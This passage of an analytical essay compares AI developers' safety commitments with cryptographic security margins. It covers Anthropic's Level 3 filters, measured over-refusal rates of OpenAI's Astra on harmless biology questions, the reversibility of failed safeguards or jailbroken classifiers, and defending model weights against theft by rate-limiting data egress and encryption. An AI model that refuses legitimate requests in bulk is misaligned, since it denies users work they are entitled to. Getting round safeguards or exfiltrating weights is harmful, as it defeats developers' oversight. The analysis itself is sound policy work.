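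Anthropic's record fits this. Its Level 3 filters stayed in place after the rewrite, even though nobody proved that Opus 4 needed them. It abandoned the pause commitment before it ever had to pause, so repeated false alarms can't have been the reason. The expected burden of a single alarm was enough. NIST also postponed retiring RSA keys that were hard to replace.

The objection is stronger for individual requests. Suppose one in 10,000 biology questions comes from someone planning harm. At the rates SecureBio measured, Astra would refuse about 570 harmless questions for every harmful one, compared with about 150 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The true ratio may be lower, since testers often choose harmless questions that look suspicious. Even so, many legitimate users would have questions refused, and some would switch to a less careful competitor.

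Milder responses at lower levels could reduce these costs. Google DeepMind tries this with its tracked levels, but for weapons they are hard to tell apart from the critical ones. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the lower level covers "significant" harm and the higher one "severe" harm, but the company doesn't explain the difference. OpenAI's approach with Astra is easier to apply because it limits some users' access and leaves the model available to everyone else.

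### What an owner can take back

If a margin runs out anyway, the damage depends on what the owner still controls.

| What has failed | What the owner can still do | What nobody can undo |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm protecting new messages | Switch to another algorithm or a longer key | Nothing, if no one recorded earlier messages |
| The encryption of data an eavesdropper has copied | Re-encrypt the owner's own copy | The eavesdropper can read the old copy |
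| The safeguards of a model on its developer's computers | Restrict, retest or withdraw the model | Users keep the answers they already have |
| The secrecy of a model's weights | Protect the next model better | Every copy keeps working |

An online model is the easiest of these to correct. Anthropic aims to strengthen its classifiers against a newly found jailbreak within days or weeks, and can withdraw a vetted user's exemption. OpenAI can make Astra refuse more requests from accounts it considers risky.

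Answers that users have already received are more like captured data. Some lose their value when software makers repair the flaws an attack relies on. Astra found such flaws, and OpenAI reported them to the makers. Dangerous biological knowledge has no remedy that works as quickly.

The best way to protect weights is to notice a theft before it is complete. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, which gives it time to notice a theft because the files are so large. A thief could copy a one-terabyte file in about 17 minutes at a gigabyte a second, but would need more than 11 days at a megabyte a second. A 256-bit key is only 32 bytes long, so a speed limit can't protect it.

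OpenAI encrypts Astra's weights as another layer of protection, but a thief could store the encrypted file and wait for a better attack, as an eavesdropper might with the clinic's records. The key would therefore need to be long enough to withstand attacks for as long as the model could do serious harm.

Irreversible failures need the widest margins, but Anthropic has kept its firm commitments mainly for failures it can correct. It designed its Level 3 security mainly to stop sophisticated criminals and other non-state groups. According to Mowshowitz, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, doesn't think the company should slow down just because it can't prevent the theft of its weights.
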